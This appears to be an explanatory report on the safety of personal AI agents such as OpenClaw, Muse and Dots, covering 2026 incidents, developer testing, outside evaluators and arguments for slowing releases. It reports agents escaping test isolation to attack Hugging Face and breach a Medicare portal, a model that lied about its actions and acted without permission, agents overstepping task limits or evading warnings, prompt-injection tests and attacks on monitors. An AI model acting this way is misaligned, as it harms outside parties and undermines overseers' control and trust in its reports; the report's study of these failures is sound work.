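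At first, use of OpenClaw grew much faster than anyone could examine it. By 31 January, when the first wave of advisories began, the number of installations visible online had grown about twentyfold in less than a week. By September, developers were fixing the flaws auditors found before disclosing them. The developers got much better at fixing individual flaws during 2026, but the default settings still didn't suit the program's larger audience.

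### Incidents with laboratories' own agents

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents that AI companies were developing or testing. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those 700 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores, rather than to steal the answers.

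By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of the company's agents also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

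We can't estimate from these cases how often Dots or Muse will misbehave. Most people never ask an agent to attack a computer system, and a consumer product has its own permissions and confirmation steps. An evaluation may also run hundreds of agents on one difficult problem, giving them far more chances to find a weakness than a single agent booking a flight.

The incidents are still relevant to consumer products. The Hugging Face agents got around the isolation meant to contain them, and cloud agents like Dots and Muse also depend on isolation. The Hugging Face agents also caused harm while pursuing a goal someone had given them. Luo's agent did something similar on a much smaller scale, so this kind of failure can happen without an unusual test or a hostile user.

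The Medicare breach also shows how slowly news of an incident can reach the people it affects. The Australian government went about three months without learning that an agent had breached its portal, so the owner of a personal agent could easily miss a leaked document. Testing also poses risks to outsiders such as Hugging Face and the Australian government, which had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

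### Why there is still no rate of harm

Security tests estimate the chance that an attack works once it reaches an agent. To calculate the chance that an ordinary task ends in harm, we'd also need to know how often attacks arrive. Suppose a quarter of attacks work and a service handles 2.5 million tasks a day. About 63 attacks would succeed every day if one task in 10,000 contained an attack, but only about one every 16 days if one task in 10 million did.

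An average success rate can also understate the danger, because it includes the researchers' failed attacks, while a criminal who finds one that works can repeat it on thousands of people. The average may overstate the danger for an owner who has changed the default settings, installs no outside skills and approves every payment.

Incident reports show that certain harms happened, but nobody knows how many others went unreported or how many tasks went well. The harms that people notice are also unlikely to be typical. Luo could see his dating profile, but the victims of a skill that silently copies their files may never find out. OpenClaw's fame also distorts the numbers, because it attracted both attackers and researchers. OpenAI's 19 cases partly reflect its decision to publish them, so a company with no published cases may just be less open.

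OpenClaw's long public record of problems isn't evidence that Muse or Dots is safer, because outsiders can take OpenClaw apart on their own computers but can test the other two only through the finished products. Running in a company's cloud avoids some of OpenClaw's weaknesses, since owners can't accidentally put the control page on the public internet and the company can fix a flaw for everyone at once. But like OpenClaw, these agents read emails and web pages that strangers wrote, and a single mistake in a central service can expose every customer on the same day, as happened to Moltbook's users.

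## What developers test and publish before release

Steinberger could publish OpenClaw on GitHub in November 2025 without showing anyone a test result, and anyone who modifies the program can publish their version the same way. Most of the testing came after release, when researchers attacked it and Trail of Bits audited it. Developers of the models used in OpenClaw often publish safety reports, but those reports can't cover a harness that someone else wrote, and the harness can make the same model much easier to attack.

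Meta and OpenAI could test their whole product before anyone used it. Meta launched Muse as a consumer product and described its protections in general terms. OpenAI built Dots on GPT-6 Astra, a model it had released 26 days earlier. The model came with a system card, a developer's published report on how it tested a model or product and what risks it found. On the day Dots launched, OpenAI added an appendix about the agent to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Outsiders therefore know much more about how Dots behaves in tests than about how Muse does, although nearly all of the evidence on Dots comes from OpenAI.

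### Safeguards in Muse and Dots

Each of Meta's Muse agents runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that also holds the user's data, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). At launch, Meta offered Muse only to adults in the United States. The article gives no test figures for either measure. Because the agent and the data share a machine, this design probably protects users from each other more than it protects a user from their own hijacked agent.

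More detail is available for Dots. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists the main safeguards, and Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) summarises OpenAI's help pages. A dash in the table means only that the launch report doesn't describe that safeguard, so Muse may well have it.

| Safeguard | Muse | Dots | Results in the Dots appendix |
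|---|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual computer | One for the agent and the user's data | Own cloud computer and browser | None on whether the isolation holds |
| Sign-in handling | – | Owner approves the use of a saved login | None |
| User rules | – | Custom Rules | None on Custom Rules, but some on changed permissions |
| Check before actions | – | A second model can block an action | Tests on altered and real requests |
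| Approvals | – | Asks before payments and bookings | Tests in simulated work |
| Limited rollout | Adults in the US | Adults on some paid plans | – |

The virtual computer keeps Dots away from the files on its owner's laptop. The strength of that isolation matters more than it would have a year ago, because newer models are better at breaking out. On a test called Sandbox Bench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. The targets didn't include the computers that Dots runs on, so the result isn't evidence that those computers would fail, but it is a reason to want a published test of them.

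Since 2 December, Dots has been able to log in to some websites with its owner's saved passwords, once the owner approves. If the password is stored in 1Password, a password manager, OpenAI says the model never receives it. But the agent stays signed in until the session expires, so a hijacked agent could still use the account without the password. The protection also doesn't cover passwords pasted into the chat.

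Owners can write Custom Rules and decide whether Dots must ask before opening each new website. OpenAI says Dots is designed to ask before making a payment or booking, and that owners must perform the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, themselves. Owners have less control over memory, because they can't view or delete individual memories. This gap matters because attacks through memory files worked well on OpenClaw, and an owner who suspects that a malicious email planted something in memory can't look for it.

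OpenAI limited the agent to a smaller group of users for about two months. It then extended the agent to Plus subscribers on the same day that it added the saved logins, which increased both the number of users and the damage a hijacked agent could do. Releasing the two changes a few weeks apart would have made any new problem easier to trace.

OpenAI placed tighter restrictions on its previous generation of agents. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that launched with memory switched off to stop attackers from using prompt injections to steal data stored there. When the agent was working in a sensitive account, such as email or banking, it paused if its user stopped watching. Dots has memory and is meant to work while its owner does something else. OpenAI had said it might revisit these restrictions, and its newer models do resist attacks better, but it has used some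 of that improvement to give agents more freedom.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI tested Dots' resistance to prompt injection by sending it simulated email. In each of 100 runs, the agent received 500 messages, including 166 attacks meant to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, the attacker kept revising a single email in response to what Dots did, and none of the 2,638 attempts worked.

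These are strong results, but they don't establish a rate of zero. If the 2,638 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.1%. But they came from 100 chains of revised emails, so they weren't fully independent. If each chain should count as one trial, the data only rule out a success rate above about 3% per chain. The attacks also all came from versions of GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train its models to resist injections, so a criminal with a different approach might do better.

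OpenAI also had people attack Dots by posing as co-workers or online marketplaces. In early rounds, they found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and when it asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised its confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios. It launched Dots with some known vulnerabilities, which it judged acceptable because the attacks were hard to reproduce and typically needed a lot of setup, along with either advanced techniques or very permissive instructions from the user. The need for permissive instructions is less reassuring than the other conditions, since a large part of what people want from a personal agent is being able to tell it "just deal with my inbox."

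The most worrying result came from a test with no attacker, in which OpenAI gave Dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a last one. OpenAI often changed what the agent was allowed to do during the sequence without announcing it, so Dots had to infer the limits from records and earlier decisions. Dots never caused a severe breach, but it overstepped its task in 8.6% of the shorter sequences and 19.7% of the longer ones, typically by carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document.

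If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate from 8.6% to only about 14%. The higher observed rate may be due to chance, or agents may lose track of limits as work accumulates. Someone who uses Dots for a year will give it hundreds of tasks, far outside the tested range.

Dots did better when the change was explicit, passing all 17 cases in which someone clearly changed its permissions partway through a task. A perfect score on 17 cases is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. Overall, it passed 45 of the 49 cases of changed permissions or scope, and OpenAI considers the other four somewhat ambiguous.

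GPT-6 Astra was less reliable at obeying warnings. When a warning prohibited an action, the model tried to get around the warning in 15% to 17% of runs, whether it had four simulated minutes or a simulated year to work. OpenAI stresses that most of these situations were low-stakes and that it had turned off controls outside the model that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

One of those controls is Auto-review, in which a separate model examines certain actions and can block them. OpenAI tested it on records of its employees' Dots, edited so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence that gave permission. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories. The reviewer generally did well but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer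 blocked ordinary work.

In all of these tests, a model that suspects it is being evaluated may behave better than it otherwise would. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of runs, compared with 0.75% in the original records. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation and adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

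### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before it launched Dots, OpenAI cancelled a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in ChatGPT and Codex in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. Jain said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

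Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model, and Zeff wrote that the company would work on the safety of future models instead. The release therefore seems to have been cancelled, although Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay.

Both faults would be especially harmful in a personal agent. If the traveller's agent tells her it has cancelled her hotel when it hasn't, she has no reason to check until the charge appears. Approvals and a weekly look at the agent's activity work only if its account is true, or if the harness keeps a separate record that she reads.

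On one reading, the checks worked. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and OpenAI halted the release of an improved model just before its annual developer conference, when it had a strong commercial reason to show something new. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli compared the decision to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. He found it odd that anyone would debate it.

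Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's standard had risen. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent even though it did worse than a version of its predecessor, Operator, on some safety tests. In one test of resistance to data theft, ChatGPT agent scored 67% and the older agent 75%. OpenAI relied on extra restrictions, such as disabled memory, to make up for this. Fourteen months later, OpenAI stopped a release because of a decline in safety. The two cases differ in many ways, though, and the later decline may simply have been larger.

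On the other reading, OpenAI caught the problem late. It had planned to release the model within days or weeks, so the faults had survived training and much of the preparation for launch. Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The same training may therefore have produced both the persistence, which was a selling point, and the unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI already knew about this kind of behaviour. The week before, it had also paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

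Finding faults late isn't necessarily a bad sign, since developers can only run their final tests on a finished model. It would help to know whether GPT-6.1 Astra was already in wide use inside OpenAI, which had introduced alignment tests that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it internally. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed at that stage, the safeguard worked as intended. If it passed and the faults appeared only later, the early tests missed them, and OpenAI's staff and systems were exposed in the meantime.

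The first reading seems better supported as far as the public is concerned, because the model never reached it. But one stopped release can't show how often the tests miss a problem. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such choices. He also warned that training a model until it passes the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause.

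The case also leaves it unclear how safe a model must be for release. Jain described GPT-6.1 Astra as worse than its predecessor, and much of the GPT-6 Astra card compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. If, in practice, a new model only has to be at least as safe as the last one, total harm can still grow as use grows.

### How long developers test

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said it took two months to find some of its dangerous abilities. Some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

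How long testing took in 2026 is less clear. Soon after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which suggests that it studied the model for at least several weeks. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on 22 September and Dots on 29 September, and GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described the pace as "breakneck". Short gaps between releases may mean that the same specialists have to examine several products at once. They don't prove that testing was short, because a company can test products in parallel.

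The system card offers some evidence of haste. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI rewrote parts of the alignment section to explain the limits of its tests more clearly. On 22 September, it corrected some health results because it had misconfigured a test. People who read the card on launch day therefore had less accurate information than those who read it three weeks later. Still, correcting a report in public is good practice, and neither change appears to have altered the decision to release.

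Automation can greatly shorten some tests. For example, a computer can send an agent 50,000 emails much faster than they would normally arrive. Tests of long-running behaviour are harder to shorten. OpenAI gave the model time budgets of up to one simulated year, with a clock and a tool for waiting, but noted that the one-year setting was further from the model's training and that the model spent less simulated time on tasks. A simulated year also contains fewer strange emails, forgotten permissions and changed plans than a real one. The only way to learn what an agent does after six months with one owner may be to wait six months, which no developer does before a launch.

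### Most agents come with less documentation

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, shows how unusual the Dots appendix is. It covers 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business tools, and records 45 fields for each, based on public information and correspondence with developers.

For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card specific to the agent. Developers may have run tests that they kept private, so these figures don't measure how much testing took place. The index describes agents as they stood at the end of 2025, before Muse and Dots existed, so a newer count could be better or worse.

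If a developer tests its agent but doesn't publish a report, buyers can't tell it from a careless company, and it gets little commercial reward for its work. Publishing also puts a developer at a disadvantage, because journalists can quote a result like the 19.7% figure for Dots but have no such figure for an agent whose developer published nothing.

### What company safety frameworks cover

The largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published frameworks that identify the abilities that would make a model too dangerous without stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests each new model in these areas and compares the results with two thresholds, High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the planned safeguards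 and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework rates a model High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and use of important flaws. A model is rated Critical if it can discover unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without human direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the first model the company had rated Critical. The framework therefore required safeguards even while only OpenAI's staff were using the model. The company encrypted the model's files, monitored all of its work with tools, and began with a period of restricted internal use.

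Applying the thresholds involves judgement. OpenAI sets a High threshold on each of four biology tests. GPT-6 Sol passed two and missed a third, scoring 79.2% against a threshold of 80%, but OpenAI cautiously treated it as High. A company under commercial pressure could use the same flexibility to decide the other way, and outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong.

The framework's larger limitation for personal agents is that it covers only severe harm. An agent that buys the wrong sofa or forwards a medical letter to a colleague doesn't come near any of its thresholds. The 2025 card for ChatGPT agent covers such mistakes in a separate section on product risks. It reports, for example, that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, but the framework doesn't set a percentage that is good enough. The three abilities it tracks also don't include deception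 or overstepping permission, the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision to stop that model apparently depended on other internal standards, which makes it harder to predict whether OpenAI would do the same again.

The framework's April 2025 version also covers any significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI conducted a new review for Dots, which carried over GPT-6 Astra's capability ratings without new capability tests but checked that the safeguards against misuse still worked in the new harness. The safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in that harness and 85% in the Codex harness. The Safety Advisory Group also reviewed a separate report on the safeguards for Dots.

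OpenAI itself decides which changes count as significant. A new always-on product clearly does. Letting that product use saved passwords is harder to classify, because it doesn't make the model more capable but does increase the damage one mistake can do. The results in the Dots appendix date from September, before the product could use saved passwords. No company review would catch some other changes, such as an owner connecting another mailbox, letting the agent open any website without asking, or using it long enough for it to build up a year of memories.

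## Outside evaluation when releases come quickly

Outside evaluators can check a company's judgement of its own products, but they depend on the company for access and must fit their work around its release dates. Most of their published work covers the models behind personal agents, not the agents themselves. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has published the fullest record, including how long it had with each model and what it couldn't find out.

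### How short release cycles get in the way

A company that wants an outside evaluation before launch has to hand over the model while its own staff are still working on it. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. If a developer keeps training the model or changes its safeguards after such a test, the results describe a slightly different system from the one customers get, and the testers can't tell how different without testing again.

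Limited access also narrows what testers can examine. METR had ten business days each with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) based its judgement of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. It didn't try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended.

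Tests also become too easy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR said it would need more hard tasks ready to use. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. Timing three people on each of 30 forty-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work, and someone has to design and check the tasks first. METR can hire many people at once, but it didn't publish results with longer tasks until November, more than five months after the Mythos 5 evaluation. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models would have nearly tripled in that time.

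The same post criticizes METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses many programmers use, even though much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from harnesses. Running every model in the same simple harness makes sense for comparing models, but it is less useful for judging a personal agent, whose tools and permissions can change the week after a test.

Few organisations can do this work. Between 9 June and 9 November, METR published summaries of five pre-release evaluations, covering four Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same months it investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Its Opus 5.5 summary is dated 22 September and its observations on Mythos 5.2 are dated the next day. A shortage of skilled people whom companies will trust with their secrets is probably a bigger constraint than money, since METR raised commitments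 of about $71 million in the six months to August.

A finding about one model may not hold for the next. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less honest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis is limited by sudden changes in abilities and tendencies as models grow. Newer models may also recognise more of the tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares how often Anthropic's models internally treated an audit as a test and let that affect a choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If a newer model behaves better in tests, that could be partly because it is better at recognising them. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size of this effect, or even its direction.

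Some harms appear only after release. A failure that happens once in a million tasks has about a 1% chance of turning up in 10,000 test runs. If Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users each delegated one task a day, it would happen two or three times a day. Attackers also have little reason to study an agent before many people use it.

### METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both versions of the model on 9 November. Fable, the general-use version, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. The system card included a summary by METR (2026), whose observations dated from 23 September.

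METR accessed the model through an API, which lets outside software send text to a model and receive its answers. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a researcher. METR did the work without pay and drafted the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording.

METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on what Anthropic told it and on one test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain about this.

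The first conclusion seems fairly reliable, because METR's own test and Anthropic's information both supported it. The second is a broader judgement based on limited evidence. Neither conclusion covers whether a personal agent will forward a private letter to the wrong person, because METR was studying the model's effect on AI research.

In its later assessment of Anthropic, METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early", so the released model may have been better or worse at some tasks than the one METR tested. In the summary that came out with the model, METR referred readers to that assessment, published four days before the launch, for a broader view based on much more internal information.

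### How much the frontier moves in 47 days

The observations were 47 days old at release. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 109.6 days, so over that period the frontier trend grows by a factor of

2^(47/109.6) ≈ 1.35

or about 35%. With the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January, it would be 28%.

This calculation measures how quickly a general judgement about the frontier goes out of date, such as the view that the best models can't yet run a research programme alone. It doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 became 35% more capable while it waited for release. A finished model doesn't improve as time passes, and the trend can't show what Anthropic changed after METR's test.

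Other assessments were based on older information when they were published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Two later METR reviews covered Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July.

| Subject | Evidence up to | Published | Days | Growth in the frontier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 23 September | 9 November | 47 | 35% |
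| Agents inside four companies | 16 March | 19 May | 64 | 50% |
| Misalignment at Anthropic | 15 July | 20 October | 97 | 85% |
| Automated research at Anthropic | 15 July | 5 November | 113 | 104% |

By comparison, growth over ten business days of testing is about 9%. The results therefore age mostly while people write, review and wait to publish the report, so shortening the tests would do little to keep them current. Evaluators could publish sooner, but a report that appears before the launch would reveal an unreleased product.

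How much a 47-day delay matters depends on the margin of safety. The delay is tolerable if a model would need a horizon ten times as long to become dangerous, because the trend takes about a year to produce that increase. But if a horizon only 1.3 times as long would make it dangerous, the trend reaches it in under 47 days, so the judgement is out of date before anyone reads it. Evaluators can't tell which case applies if their tests have become too easy.

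### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company can argue that a model is safe because it couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan, because it wouldn't try, or because someone would catch it. In its August report, Anthropic uses all three arguments to conclude that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of 15 July.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version by Anthropic made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker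 than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable, so this agreement can't be assumed to apply to later models. Anthropic had already released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by the time the review appeared. As capabilities grow, the argument would have to rely more on safeguards, but in December the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

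METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

METR's findings were less reassuring about a different danger, that AI could automate so much AI research that progress becomes too fast to control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it 16 weeks later. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for this danger either. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing METR's estimate of how much AI was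 already speeding up Anthropic's research.

An earlier review by METR relied on evidence that arrived after a model's release. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found in May that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that report. It agreed because later tests, and months without any public report of the model automating a key field, had made the conclusion more credible. By then, customers had been using the model for about three months.

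Evidence that emerges after a model's release can be worrying. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 records. The fourth dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, so nobody could have considered it when the model came out or during METR's review in May. After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

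### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some outside evaluators work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

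OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for project scope, conflicts of interest and publication. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, covering training, tests and internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its access, so readers can tell whether the team found no problem or couldn't investigate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns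 a high score without doing the task as intended.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and praises the choice of groups, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

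Others doubt that access makes an evaluator an effective check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people under review would normally have to step aside from the audit.

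The reviews METR published after Gyges wrote this are some evidence against the worry about independence, since they contain criticisms that Anthropic would surely have preferred to avoid, but they don't address the point about authority. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but unlike a bank with its examiners, Anthropic can send the evaluators away.

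Staffing also limits evaluation. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records. Six people working full time would need more than 600 years to read them at one minute each. Any evaluator therefore has to rely on automated searches, but Anthropic's first one, run by an AI agent, had missed the group of records that contained the January incident.

### Which delays inside access removes

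Embedded evaluators don't have to wait for a two-week testing period just before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A team present during training could examine the behaviour while the company can still change the model, and could check whether early results still hold for the released version. Whether the OpenAI teams can do this depends on the scope each has agreed.

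Access also allows more up-to-date judgements. On 5 November METR published both its review of Anthropic's July models and an assessment of how much AI was accelerating the company's research in October. The review was 16 weeks out of date, while the assessment was at most about five. Evidence from inside a company can also make up for tests that have become too easy, since a record of what staff delegate to a model has no maximum score.

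Publication can still be slow or incomplete. Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from that October assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which helps readers judge the gaps but doesn't let them check the reasoning. Outsiders also can't repeat a test that depends on confidential records. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

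Some outside work isn't tied to a launch. In a project published in October, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in the spring. Repairing a monitor can help with every model that runs under it, so such findings probably stay useful longer than a score for one model, though a more capable model may find new ways around the monitor.

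Testing after release lets evaluators use the finished version and take as long as they need, but people are already exposed to any danger the model poses. On 1 December, 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model had solved its hardest simulated network. OpenAI had already rated the model's hacking ability as Critical, so the result confirmed a known danger. If OpenAI had missed the danger, the warning would have come about three months after release.

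This work does little yet for consumer products. The teams at Anthropic and OpenAI are mainly studying models and the controls around them inside the companies, not what happens when an agent has access to someone's mailbox and bank card. Meta took part in METR's pilot assessment in February and March, about six months before it released Muse, but the assessment covered agents used inside the company.

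## Arguments and rules about slowing releases

A company can slow model development by training its next model later or making it less capable. It can also slow agent products by offering an agent to fewer people or giving it fewer powers. In September, OpenAI slowed model development but not products when it launched Dots on an existing model the day after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. A company could also do the reverse, keeping every agent off the market while running more powerful ones internally.

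The two kinds of slowdown protect against different things. Withdrawing Dots would protect a traveller's mailbox, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in a test. Delaying the next frontier model might prevent a worse attack of that kind, but existing agents would still read malicious emails. In expert comments that the Science Media Centre collected after the cancellation, Baronchelli says companies should slow deployment when they haven't dealt with the risks, but continue the research needed to understand them.

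### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules made early, on limited evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, harm may come first, and it may then be too late to prevent more.

Personal agents make the dilemma worse because much of the evidence comes from people using them. A three-month investigation of Muse, begun on launch day, would have finished well after the agent passed 10 million accounts. A test with a few hundred volunteers would have put far fewer people at risk but would probably have missed rare failures.

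The review describes two ways to ease the dilemma. A government or company can decide in advance which findings will trigger which measures, so that it doesn't have to begin the debate when the evidence arrives. Or it can require the developer to show that a system is safe before release. Under the second option, missing evidence counts against release, but people must first agree on what would show that a system is safe, and no such agreement exists for personal agents.

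### Withdrawing agents until they are reliable

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wants companies to take agents off the market. He had thought for some time that OpenAI was handling its incidents badly. After similar incidents came to light at Anthropic, Marcus (2026) concluded in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that the problem went beyond one company and that nobody could trust the current generation of agents. He compares them to cars with defective brakes.

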